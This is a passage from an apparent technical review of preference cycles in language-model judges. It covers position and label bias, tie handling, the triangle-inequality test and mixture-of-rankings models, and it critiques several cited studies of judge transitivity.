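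Their argument compares the models with a simulated judge whose log-scores for the options are equally spaced. They prove that this judge's expected number of cycles grows in proportion to n, the number of options. The number of triples grows with the cube of n, so the cycle rate shrinks roughly as 1/n². The proof is sound. Nearly all cycles involve close neighbours, and as the list gets longer, almost all triples contain options that are far apart.

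The fixed step is a problem because it makes the range of scores grow with the number of options. With a step of 0.3 between adjacent options, thirty options span 8.7 units of log-score and about 3.9% of triples form cycles. With 561 options, the same step gives a span of 168, and the cycle rate falls to around 0.01%. The odds that the judge picks the top option over the bottom one are then e^168 to 1. A longer list of households doesn't widen the gap between the most and least vulnerable that much, because new households mostly fall somewhere between those already on the list.

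Suppose instead that every household's score is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the same whether the list has 50 names or 5,000. The chance that any three households form a cycle then doesn't depend on how many others are on the list, so the expected cycle rate is constant. It can also match the observed rates. If log-scores are spread evenly over a range of 9.5, about 4% of triples cycle, and ranges between 8 and 14 cover all the rates in the table above.

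Pokharel and colleagues cite the simulations of Negahban and colleagues as a precedent for equal spacing. But by their own account, the step between neighbours in those simulations is a constant divided by n. The total range therefore stays almost the same as options are added, and the cycle rate levels off instead of falling to zero.

A more basic problem is how the study measured the change in the rate with n. It took one set of answers and counted cycles among random subsets of the people. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected rate is the same at every size, whatever produced the answers. Even the equally spaced judge would show a level rate under this procedure, because removing options at random also widens the steps between those that remain.

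So the level cycle rate neither refutes nor supports noise as the explanation. It does justify the practical advice, since a small random sample of options gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate for the full list.

Comparing the three win rates within each triple could refute the explanation that the cycles are noise. Chawla and colleagues did this with a test of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the top option to beat the bottom one at least as often as the top beats the middle and as the middle beats the bottom. For nearly every model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that the judgments come from a single noisy ranking.

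### Cycles among near-equal options

If chance causes the cycles, they should be most common among options of nearly equal quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three options spaced 1 unit of log-score apart form a cycle 13% of the time, while three options spaced 3 units apart do so 0.4% of the time.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested how judges behave on close and distant pairs. They used texts whose true distance was known: 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for difficulty and 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Six small models (two from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, two Ministral and two Gemma) judged each pair in both orders.

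On the reading passages, five of the six models gave the same verdict in both orders for 57% to 73% of the closest quarter of pairs and for 90% to 97% of the most distant quarter. The smallest Gemma model did so for only 9% and 46%, because it nearly always chose whichever text came first. The pattern was the same for the essays.

Brocai and Becker argue that a well-calibrated judge should produce flips on close pairs. If two texts are equally good, the formula gives both answers the same probability, so a reversal is no evidence of error and tends to average out over many comparisons. A reversal on a distant pair is a real mistake and can move a text up or down the ranking. Their results fit this. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one. The share of transitivity violations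 correlated at −0.61, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing several measures. Twelve data points are too few to show that cycles are harmless, but the results do suggest that a cycle count is a weak way to choose between judges.

The four downloadable models ran without random sampling, though, so their verdicts flipped because the order changed. The flips in this study are therefore not quite evidence about chance. When two options are close, a small influence from any source is enough to decide the verdict.

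None of the six judges produced a strict cycle on either collection, but they did produce violations that involve ties. Brocai and Becker recorded a tie whenever a judge's answers differed between the two orders, and in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples a judge tied A with B and B with C but separated A from C. They regard many of these violations as legitimate, because a judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still see the difference between A and C.

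A measured cycle rate of zero is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because recording close calls as ties lowers the rate by itself. The smallest non-zero shares in the results are 0.4%, which suggests about 250 triples per judge. With that many triples, a judge with a true cycle rate of 1% would show no cycles about one time in twelve.

Brocai and Becker also cite a finding that 85% to 90% of transitivity violations come from ties. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) reported it in *TrustJudge*, where they had models judge answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. They too asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed, and their prompt also let the judge declare a tie. The range comes from two judges. In 84.6% of the violations for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, A tied with B and B tied with C, but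 A did not tie with C.

Wang and colleagues call the remaining 10% to 15% of violations circular, but their definition also covers triples in which A beats B, B beats C, and A only ties with C. True cycles therefore make up at most 10% to 15% of violations, and all the others involve at least one tie.

That leaves very few true cycles. For Llama-3.1-70B, 15.2% of sets of five answers contained at least one violation. Each set contains ten triples, so if the violations were scattered at random, under 2% of triples contained one. If at most a tenth of those were cycles, true cycles would make up at most about 0.2% of triples.

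Most of the violations disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed how they combined the two orders. Instead of declaring a tie when the verdicts differed, they added up the probabilities that the judge gave each verdict in the two orders and chose the verdict with the largest total. The share of sets of four with a violation fell from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 20.3% to 3.8% for the 8B model. Some of that drop is automatic, because fewer ties leave fewer chances for tie violations. But the new method's verdicts also matched the human-checked ones more often (81.7% instead of 75.7% for the 8B model), so the small probability differences it used to break ties did carry some information about quality.

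Cycles among near-equal options are therefore less worrying than cycles among options that are far apart, but they don't prove that chance is the cause. Position bias also mostly affects close pairs, and a mixture of rankings could produce the same pattern if the rankings mainly disagree about similar options. Testers can learn more by sorting the cycles by the gaps in average win rate between their options and repeating the comparisons in those with the widest gaps. Noise seldom produces cycles there, so the ones that persist when repeated are the hardest to attribute to chance.

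## Checking whether order, labels and wording explain the cycles

Repeating the questions removes cycles that come from chance, but not cycles caused by a bias that appears on every run. A judge that always picks the option shown first will produce a cycle when the pairs are shown as A–B, B–C and C–A, because it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing the order within each pair reverses the cycle. If the order within each pair is random, one triple in four will form a cycle on average, the same rate as for coin flips.

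A weaker bias can produce a cycle even when the judge has a real ranking. Suppose that A is best, B is in the middle and C is worst, and that without position bias the judge would pick A over B and B over C 82% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. Suppose also that the judge's position bias is strong enough to make it pick the first of two equal options 88% of the time, and that every pair shows the worse option first. The judge then picks C over B 62% of the time, B over A 62% of the time, and A over C 73% of the time. The bias outweighs the two small gaps in quality but not the large one, so the judge's preferences form a cycle.

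Something like this may have happened in the moral judgments that Wasson and colleagues collected from Llama 4. Its judgments of one set of violations fit a single ranking in one presentation order but formed a cycle in the other.

### Testing one condition at a time

The test for framing effects has five steps.

1. Ask about each pair in both orders, equally often.
2. Draw the options' labels afresh for every call and record them, so that no option or position keeps the same letter.
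3. Repeat the whole set with several wordings that ask the same question.
4. For each wording, compute the cycle rate in each order separately and then with the two orders combined.
5. Pool the wordings only after comparing these rates.

Pooling answers across orders or wordings before checking each one for cycles can hide cycles or create them. The judge that always picks the first option forms a cycle in each order, but its pooled answers split 50–50, so the cycles disappear. Three wordings might each produce a different cycle-free ranking, and the pooled answers could still form a cycle, as the majority preferences of the three voters do in Condorcet's paradox.

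A cycle that disappears when the tester combines results from both presentation orders suggests position bias. If a cycle appears only when the tester pools results from different wordings, that suggests the model's ranking depends on the wording. Neither position bias nor wording is a likely explanation for a cycle that appears under every wording with both orders combined.

Chawla and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. They tested four wordings in both orders, giving eight conditions. Two of the wordings gave the model a role ("You are a professional comedian with refined taste in humor"). In each condition they measured how far the judgments fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, beyond what a single ranking with noise would produce. This excess was positive in all eight conditions for each of the 27 combinations of model and task that they report. Its median ranged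 from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on whom a car should hit. On average, OLMo picked the top option over the bottom one about nine percentage points less often than it should have.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that neither wording nor order explains the violations, but their controls don't fully support this. The eight conditions in their table of controls hold wording fixed, but each contains only one order. As the example with A, B and C shows, a single ranking plus a position bias can violate transitivity within one order. Their main analysis combines the orders, but it also combines the wordings, so wording remains a possible cause there. They describe a version of the data with the orders averaged, but the table doesn't give results for it.

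The published algorithm also fails to control for label bias, because it draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model tends to choose the letter K over the letter Q, the option labelled K has the same advantage in every condition, and the next pair has a different bias. This would look like structured inconsistency in the model's preferences. Drawing new letters for each call would fix the problem without adding any calls.

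### What averaging over both orders leaves behind

Averaging over both orders keeps a position bias from favoring either option. In the example above, the averaged rates are 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 86% for A over C, which removes the cycle and gives the correct ranking. But the preferences are weaker than the unbiased judge's 82% and 95%, because position decided many of the comparisons, and those average to 50%.

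Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated how much sensitivity to small differences in quality a judge loses when its judgments are averaged over both orders. If D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good answers, averaging multiplies its sensitivity by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and keeps about 36% of its sensitivity. When an unbiased judge would pick the better answer 60% of the time, this one would pick it 54% of the time. A tester would then need about 185 judgments instead of 65 for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

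When position decides some answers, a tester who averages over both orders and collects a few answers per pair will see more near-ties and chance cycles, and may blame them on an inconsistent judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows that position can weaken some preferences more than others. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions, position decided 72% of the comparisons that involved its own descriptions but 26% of the others. This lowered the share of wins for its own descriptions from 83% to 63%. Uneven weakening can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if the underlying ranking is consistent, because the top option's win rate over the bottom one may shrink more than the win rates for the other two pairs.

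The better remedy is to estimate the bias separately. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of picking A over B are

s(A) − s(B) + b if A comes first, and s(A) − s(B) − b if A comes second,

where s is an option's log-score. They point out that averaged probabilities generally don't fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model at all if b is not zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four datasets, including a position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%.

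The model can reveal cycles only if the data contain both orders of each pair. Cai and colleagues prove that b can often be estimated even when each pair appears in one order, but the proof assumes that the judge has a single ranking. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, and the tester asks only A–B, B–C and C–A, in those orders. The model then fits the three rates perfectly, with equal scores for the options and a strong bias towards the first position, so the cycle looks like position bias. With both orders there are six rates, and the model cannot fit a cycle that has nothing to do with position.

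A tester should also list the pairs whose winner depends on presentation order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports these pairs next to its ranking because the judge can't resolve them and averaging would hide this.

### Xu and colleagues' test of chatbot judges

The study by Xu and colleagues is the best-known attempt to trace cycles to position bias. It used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives chatbots 805 instructions and ranks them by how often a judge prefers their answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. Xu and colleagues had the two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare the stored answers of 20 chatbots.

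The judge saw an instruction and two answers, labelled "m" and "M", and had to reply with the label of the better one. Xu and colleagues read the probabilities of the two labels instead of counting replies. They asked about each pair twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities. In their published prompt, the first answer always has the label "m", so the study can't separate a bias towards the first position from a bias towards the lower-case label.

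They chose four sets of three chatbots by how far apart the chatbots were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They counted an averaged preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and any combination of wins and ties that no ranking can reproduce as a violation. Two of the 14 combinations in their printed list are ordinary rankings, but these must be misprints, because the results would be far higher if the analysis had used them. An appendix repeats the analysis without the tie band, and almost all the remaining violations are true cycles. The table shows both results as shares of the 805 instructions.

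| Chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, violations | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
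| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The violation rates usually quoted from this study, 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, include near-ties as well as true cycles. At least two thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's violations and at least nine tenths of GPT-3.5-Turbo's involve a near-tie. Neither judge formed true cycles on more than 3% of instructions.

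GPT-4-Turbo's violations became more frequent as the chatbots became more alike, with or without the tie band. Xu and colleagues also computed the rates for every possible set of three among the 20 chatbots and found the same peak where the gaps were smallest. This is stronger evidence than the four sets of chatbots alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was about the same whether the chatbots were close or far apart.

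### Position bias in the two judges

Xu and colleagues called a comparison consistent if the judge favoured the same answer in both orders. Over 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's instructions had at least one order-dependent comparison out of three. For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were much more common on such instructions than on those where all three comparisons were consistent. In the set with three close chatbots, 67 of the 588 instructions with an order-dependent comparison had a violation (11.4%), compared with one of the other 217 (0.5%).

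They also measured the degree of position bias by adding up how much the judge's probability changed when the two answers were swapped in each of the three comparisons. The share of violations rose steadily with this total. This is good evidence that the two go together, but weaker evidence that the bias causes the violations. The study didn't hold the quality gap between answers fixed, and when two answers are nearly equal, the judge is both more easily swayed by position and more likely to form a cycle for other reasons.

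GPT-3.5-Turbo's results make sense if it has a weak single ranking and a very strong position bias. Averaging over both answer orders would then put almost all its preferences close to 50%, producing many near-ties, and the small remaining differences would follow the ranking and rarely cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. This fits the same explanation, because always preferring the longer answer also produces a single ranking.

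To measure how much asking in both orders helped, they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen order per comparison. For GPT-4-Turbo, asking in both orders reduced violations by 17% to 44% relative to random order, and the reduction was smallest when all three chatbots were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased them. This is probably because a judge that chooses by position gives random-looking verdicts under random order, which cycle up to 25% of the time, but gives ties when asked in both orders. The ties lead to a different type of violation at a similar rate.

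### Checklists, step-by-step reasoning and ties

Xu and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with GPT-4-Turbo and the three close chatbots. For the checklist, GPT-4-Turbo wrote yes/no questions beforehand about what a good answer to the instruction should contain. For step-by-step reasoning, the judge explained its choice before naming the winner. The counts below are out of 805 instructions.

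| Prompt | All three comparisons consistent | Violations | Violations, no tie band | Of these, in consistent instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 | 1 |
| Direct answer, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 | 1 |
| Reasoning, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 | 5 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 | 5 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 | 10 |

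The checklist barely changed the results for the direct prompt. Xu and colleagues interpret the drop from 68 to 64 as a sign that explicit criteria make the judge slightly more transitive, but without the tie band the checklist leaves the number unchanged at 23.

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but doubled the number of violations. Part of the increase may come from how the study measures preferences. A judge that answers directly can put 60% on one label, but a judge that has just explained why the second answer is better will put nearly all its probability on the second label. If the explanations reach different verdicts in the two orders, the average is close to 50%, and which side of 50% it falls on is almost arbitrary. The doubling is still a reason not to assume that a judge will be more consistent if it thinks first.

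Allowing ties raised the count without the tie band from 47 to 92, and fewer instructions were consistent. Many of the 92 are probably tie violations rather than cycles, because the judge could now produce exact ties.

### Chatbot rankings that depend on the opponent

The judge's preferences between the 20 chatbots, averaged over all 805 instructions, contained no cycles in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three. When Xu and colleagues drew one of the four stored answers at random for each comparison, they found a cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Asking in both orders removed this cycle.

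The remaining differences from the win rates that a single score per model would predict were small. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Rankings against a fixed opponent were nevertheless unstable. Xu and colleagues ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each as the opponent once. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This instability is less serious than it sounds, because some of the chatbots were nearly tied. Three had AlpacaEval win rates of 14.2%, 14.4% and 14.7%, and chatbots this close will swap places after almost any change in the test, including one unrelated to transitivity.

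Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, they report a Kendall's τ with the Arena ranking of 0.821 for the fixed-opponent method and 0.863 for the round-robin. This means that, of the 190 pairs of chatbots, the fixed-opponent method put 17 in a different order from Arena and the round-robin put 13. The length correction made a much bigger difference, reducing the fixed-opponent method's misordered pairs from 35 to 17.

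A round robin of 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings instead of 19. To reduce that number, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that matches each new chatbot first with a random opponent and then with the ones closest to its current score. For a leaderboard of 20 chatbots, each newcomer needs about five opponents, and the final ranking was almost as good as the full round robin's. Xu and colleagues also found that the Bradley–Terry model works best with the judge's probabilities, and that rounding them to wins and losses first slightly lowers agreement with the Arena.

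### Position bias in newer judges

Position bias has shrunk in many newer models but not all. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. The favoured position won 50.4% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.3% for GPT-5.4, and 69.2% for Qwen 3 8B, the worst.

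Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues reran it, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. On that measure alone, it would have ranked among the most dependable judges in the study.

These totals can hide a bias that runs in opposite directions on different items. A judge that favours the first position on half the pairs and the second on the other half scores 50%, the same as an unbiased judge. The share of verdicts that change with the order does detect this bias. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%.

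Position bias depends on the task as well as the model. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only mildly biased, choosing the favoured position 54% of the time. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on the news summaries of SummEval, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders for only one. On the same data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and favoured one position much less strongly.

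*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that these effects may reflect indifference, since a model forced to choose between options it likes equally may always pick the same position. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. If this is right, averaging over both orders recovers the model's real attitude, a 50–50 split.

Several results fit this reading. Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV, a judge model that reports a probability with each choice, compare 27,367 pairs in both orders. The winner changed in 37% of pairs when the probability was below 0.5 (which is possible because JEV can also call a tie), in 1.4% when it was between 0.70 and 0.85, and never when it was above 0.95. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges' verdicts matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time when they depended on order, no better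 than guessing, and 60% to 69% of the time when they didn't.

But indifference doesn't explain the order effects of every judge. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash often changed its verdict when the order changed, even when it was confident. It was the only one of 18 judges whose accuracy rose significantly, by 6.1 points on JudgeBench, when the study averaged over both orders. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in over 99% of the comparisons they could check in both orders, and it probably wasn't indifferent in all of them.

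DeepSeek-R1-Distill and several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested are reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not by itself remove position bias or intransitive choices. It is still unclear whether this is true of the strongest current models. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models that have it, and they didn't count cycles. No study seems to have counted cycles for a frontier model with its reasoning on and each pair shown in both orders.

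### Whether the leftover cycles show a stable rule

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo also formed cycles on instructions where no comparison depended on the order. They suggest that its criteria work like rock-paper-scissors when the answers are similar. With the direct prompt, such a cycle appeared on one of the 217 instructions in the set of close chatbots, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to 2.5%.

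The two orders can also agree by chance. If three answers are equally good and the judge's verdict in each order is arbitrary but fixed, the two orders will agree on half of the pairs on average. They will agree on all three pairs in one triple out of eight, and a quarter of those triples will form a cycle. About 3% of such triples would therefore look like cycles without position bias, even though the judge has no preferences. In the version with reasoning and a checklist, 5 of the 805 instructions had such a cycle. Chance agreement could explain all five if about a fifth of the instructions had three answers that the judge couldn't tell apart.

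Making two calls per order does little to show whether the verdict changes between runs. At temperature 0, the second call mostly repeats the first, and where it doesn't, two calls are too few to measure how often the verdict changes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten reruns for only 76% to 82% of items. A verdict that differs in one run out of ten on average will still be the same in two calls 82% of the time.

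The test also can't show that a cyclic rule is absent. A rock-paper-scissors rule should matter most when the answers are close in quality, and those are the instructions where the judge's verdicts depend on the order. Xu and colleagues set these instructions aside, which removed the cases where the rule would be easiest to find. The 22 order-dependent instructions that still formed a cycle after averaging are more interesting, because a single ranking with a constant position bias can't produce cycles in averaged probabilities. But a bias that varies from pair to pair could, and so could a label effect or small random differences between calls when the preferences are near 50%.

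A tester could narrow down the cause of the cycles with few extra prompts by asking about the cyclic triples again with new labels and wordings. Four wordings in two orders make eight prompts per pair. If the verdicts were independent coin flips, all eight would agree on a given pair one time in 128, and on all three pairs of a triple about one time in two million.

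## Telling a mixture of rankings from a stable cycle

A cycle that survives repetition, both presentation orders and several wordings can still come from a mixture of rankings, in which each of the model's judgments follows some ranking. Suppose a judge compares three answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity. From best to worst, the answers rank A, then B, then C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. If the judge picks one criterion at random for each comparison, it chooses A over B two times in three, when it picks accuracy or brevity. It also chooses B over C and C over A two times in three, so its majority choices form a cycle.

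Now suppose the judge applies all three criteria every time and picks the option that wins on most of them. Its verdicts then form a cycle, like the voters' majorities in Condorcet's paradox. They are the same on every run, so the judge follows a stable cyclic rule. Both judges use the same three rankings and differ only in whether the majority across criteria is taken within each answer or when the tester totals the answers.

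The distinction comes from research on human choice. In 1954 Kenneth May wrote about people who choose by a majority of criteria, and in 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky used gambles to test a different cyclic rule, the lexicographic semiorder. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) explains that a person following this rule looks at the chance of winning first. If the two chances are too close to matter, they take the bigger prize, and otherwise they take the better chance. One of Tversky's sets of gambles ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Someone following the rule takes $5.00 over $4.75, $4.75 over $4.50, and so on down the list, but prefers the last gamble to the first.

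### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain the test with a doctoral student who always offers his adviser two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. Her choices form a cycle even though she always picks the place closer to the building where she has just taught, because she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices show no cycle, but no one drawing on a set of rankings could produce those percentages.

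The proof only requires counting. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking makes one or two of them true, never all three and never none. If every answer comes from some ranking, the rates of the three statements must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. The upper limit is the triangle inequality:

p(AB) + p(BC) + p(CA) ≤ 2

The lower limit is the upper limit applied to the reverse cycle. Many papers write the upper limit as p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because p(CA) = 1 − p(AC).

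| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Do the majorities cycle? | Can a mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 2.2 | No | No |

A judge produces the first row if it draws one of the three rankings from the example 60% of the time and flips a coin otherwise. No mixture of rankings can produce the second row, because a mixture can reach at most two thirds in all three comparisons at once. No mixture can produce the third row either, even though A beats C 60% of the time and there is no cycle. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and each of those happens in only 10% of answers. A mixture would therefore have C beat A at most 20% of the time, but in this row C wins 40% of the time.

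Counting cycles and checking the inequality are therefore separate tests, and data can pass either one and fail the other. A single ranking with noise also obeys the inequality, provided the top option beats the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, so a sum above 2 rules out both such noise and a mixture of rankings. Position bias can also push the sum above 2, so the tester must first balance the order in which the options appear.

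A sum of 2 or less doesn't rule out a cyclic rule either. If a majority-of-criteria judge follows its rule in a third of its answers and flips a coin in the rest, each rate is exactly two thirds, and a mixture of rankings fits them. Averaging over both presentation orders has a similar effect when position decides many answers, because it pulls the rates towards 50%.

For up to five options, checking every triple is enough to tell whether a mixture of rankings fits. With six or more, a mixture must also satisfy further constraints, and testing for them takes a computer search. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the five-option test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose between each pair of items up to 15 times. As the title indicates, people can change their answers often and still fit a mixture.

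### Sampling error and temperature

Sampled answers need a statistical test, because the observed rates can sum to more than 2 by chance. Tversky's main experiment had eight participants and 20 choices per pair. If the true rates are 70%, they sum to 2.1. With 20 answers per pair, the observed sum has a standard error of 0.18, nearly twice the 0.1 excess over 2. Detecting that violation 80% of the time takes about 400 answers per pair, or about 25 if the true rates are 80%.

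Many claims that people have intransitive preferences did not hold up under this kind of test. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets of pairwise choices by groups of people. Twelve fell outside what a mixture allows, but the deviation was statistically significant in only four, which is no more than chance would produce. They also cite a 1985 analysis in which only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. They argue that weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong criterion anyway, because a person with a consistent ranking at every moment can violate it, as the adviser does.

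For a language model, whether a mixture of rankings can explain a cycle also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model that answers with a single token picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 85% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the rates are 70%, and just above 2.5 they fall below two thirds, so a mixture could produce them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises rates of 60%, which a mixture can produce, to 69%, which is too high for any mixture.

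Song and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in 20 downloadable models that chose between gambles. The average number of choice sets that fitted a mixture of rankings rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, while the number that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity stayed about the same. They attribute the rise to arithmetic, since choice rates near 50% fit a mixture whatever produced them. A report that a model's answers fit a mixture therefore means little unless it also gives the temperature and the choice rates.

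### The case for a mixture

Chawla and colleagues make the most developed argument that language models' cycles come from mixtures of rankings. They tested seven downloadable models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The moral task used pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should hit. Each item combined a type of person with whether they were crossing legally.

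They first tried to explain the answers with a single noisy ranking, without assuming the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They computed each item's average win rate, then fitted a curve that uses the gap between two items' averages to predict the chance that the higher one wins. Their only requirement was that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve, each with as many answers as the real one. The real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones almost everywhere.

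The method uses the gap in average win rate in place of the gap in underlying scores. This is only approximate when scores are far apart, so tiny excesses mean little. Larger excesses are good evidence against a single ranking with noise, but they don't show which alternative is right, because a mixture of rankings, a cyclic rule, and a judge with no cycle, such as the one in the table's third row, can all violate strong stochastic transitivity.

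The second step was to fit a mixture model. For each answer, the mixture draws one of up to five rankings according to fixed weights. With some probability it then picks the answer by coin flip, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry scores of the ranking it drew. The fitting procedure favours few rankings, so unneeded ones get almost no weight. It usually recovered the known rankings in simulated data, but it failed when many rankings were similar or when most answers were coin flips.

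To check that the mixture did not fit better merely because the extra rankings made it more flexible, they hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and predicted the hidden rates, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture predicted at least as well as the single-ranking models in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for the moral choices and the isotopes' half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

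Chawla and colleagues say the gains were small because the answers about jokes and cities needed little more than one ranking. For cities, this conflicts with their own count, in which four of the seven models needed between 2.2 and 4.9 rankings. On that task, at least, the procedure found several rankings without predicting hidden pairs much better.

### Rankings behind the moral choices

The fitted rankings are easiest to interpret for the Moral Machine. In the human data, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, roughly reverses this ranking and favors law-abiding people of high status. A third has the remaining 15%. A mixture is expected here because the answers come from many different people.

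Gemma 4 31B put all its weight on one ranking. That ranking resembled the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68) and was unrelated to the third human component. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model from the same family, had the most divided answers of the models shown. One of its components spared pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers, and none of its components matched a human one. The two models' overall rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

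Other models with different overall rankings shared a component, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings but components that disagreed. If the components are real, a developer who compares only the overall rankings would miss both facts.

The factual tasks give a reason to doubt that they always are. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, which is really 19th among the 50 cities, 41st in its main component but third, almost level with New York, in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Strong stochastic transitivity was violated in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% on average. (An appendix puts the same model's overall rate at 42%, presumably with a looser definition of a violation.) Qwen 2.5 14B's ranking of Louisville varied in a similar way between components. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion"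 about particular items.

A model that switches between two positions for Denver and a model that guesses whenever it sees Denver produce much the same win rates. If Denver is third in about 40% of answers and 41st in the rest, it beats every city between those places about 40% of the time. A model that picks Denver almost at random can produce the same result. The mixture model has a coin-flip probability for each ranking but none for each item, so it can only represent guessing about one city as a disagreement between rankings. Several of the models reason before they answer, and reading their reasoning would help separate the two cases. If DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gives Denver a population in the millions and sometimes a tiny one, it is switching between two estimates rather than guessing. Chawla and colleagues list such a check as the next step, since they have no independent confirmation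 of the components.

### What the mixture study leaves open

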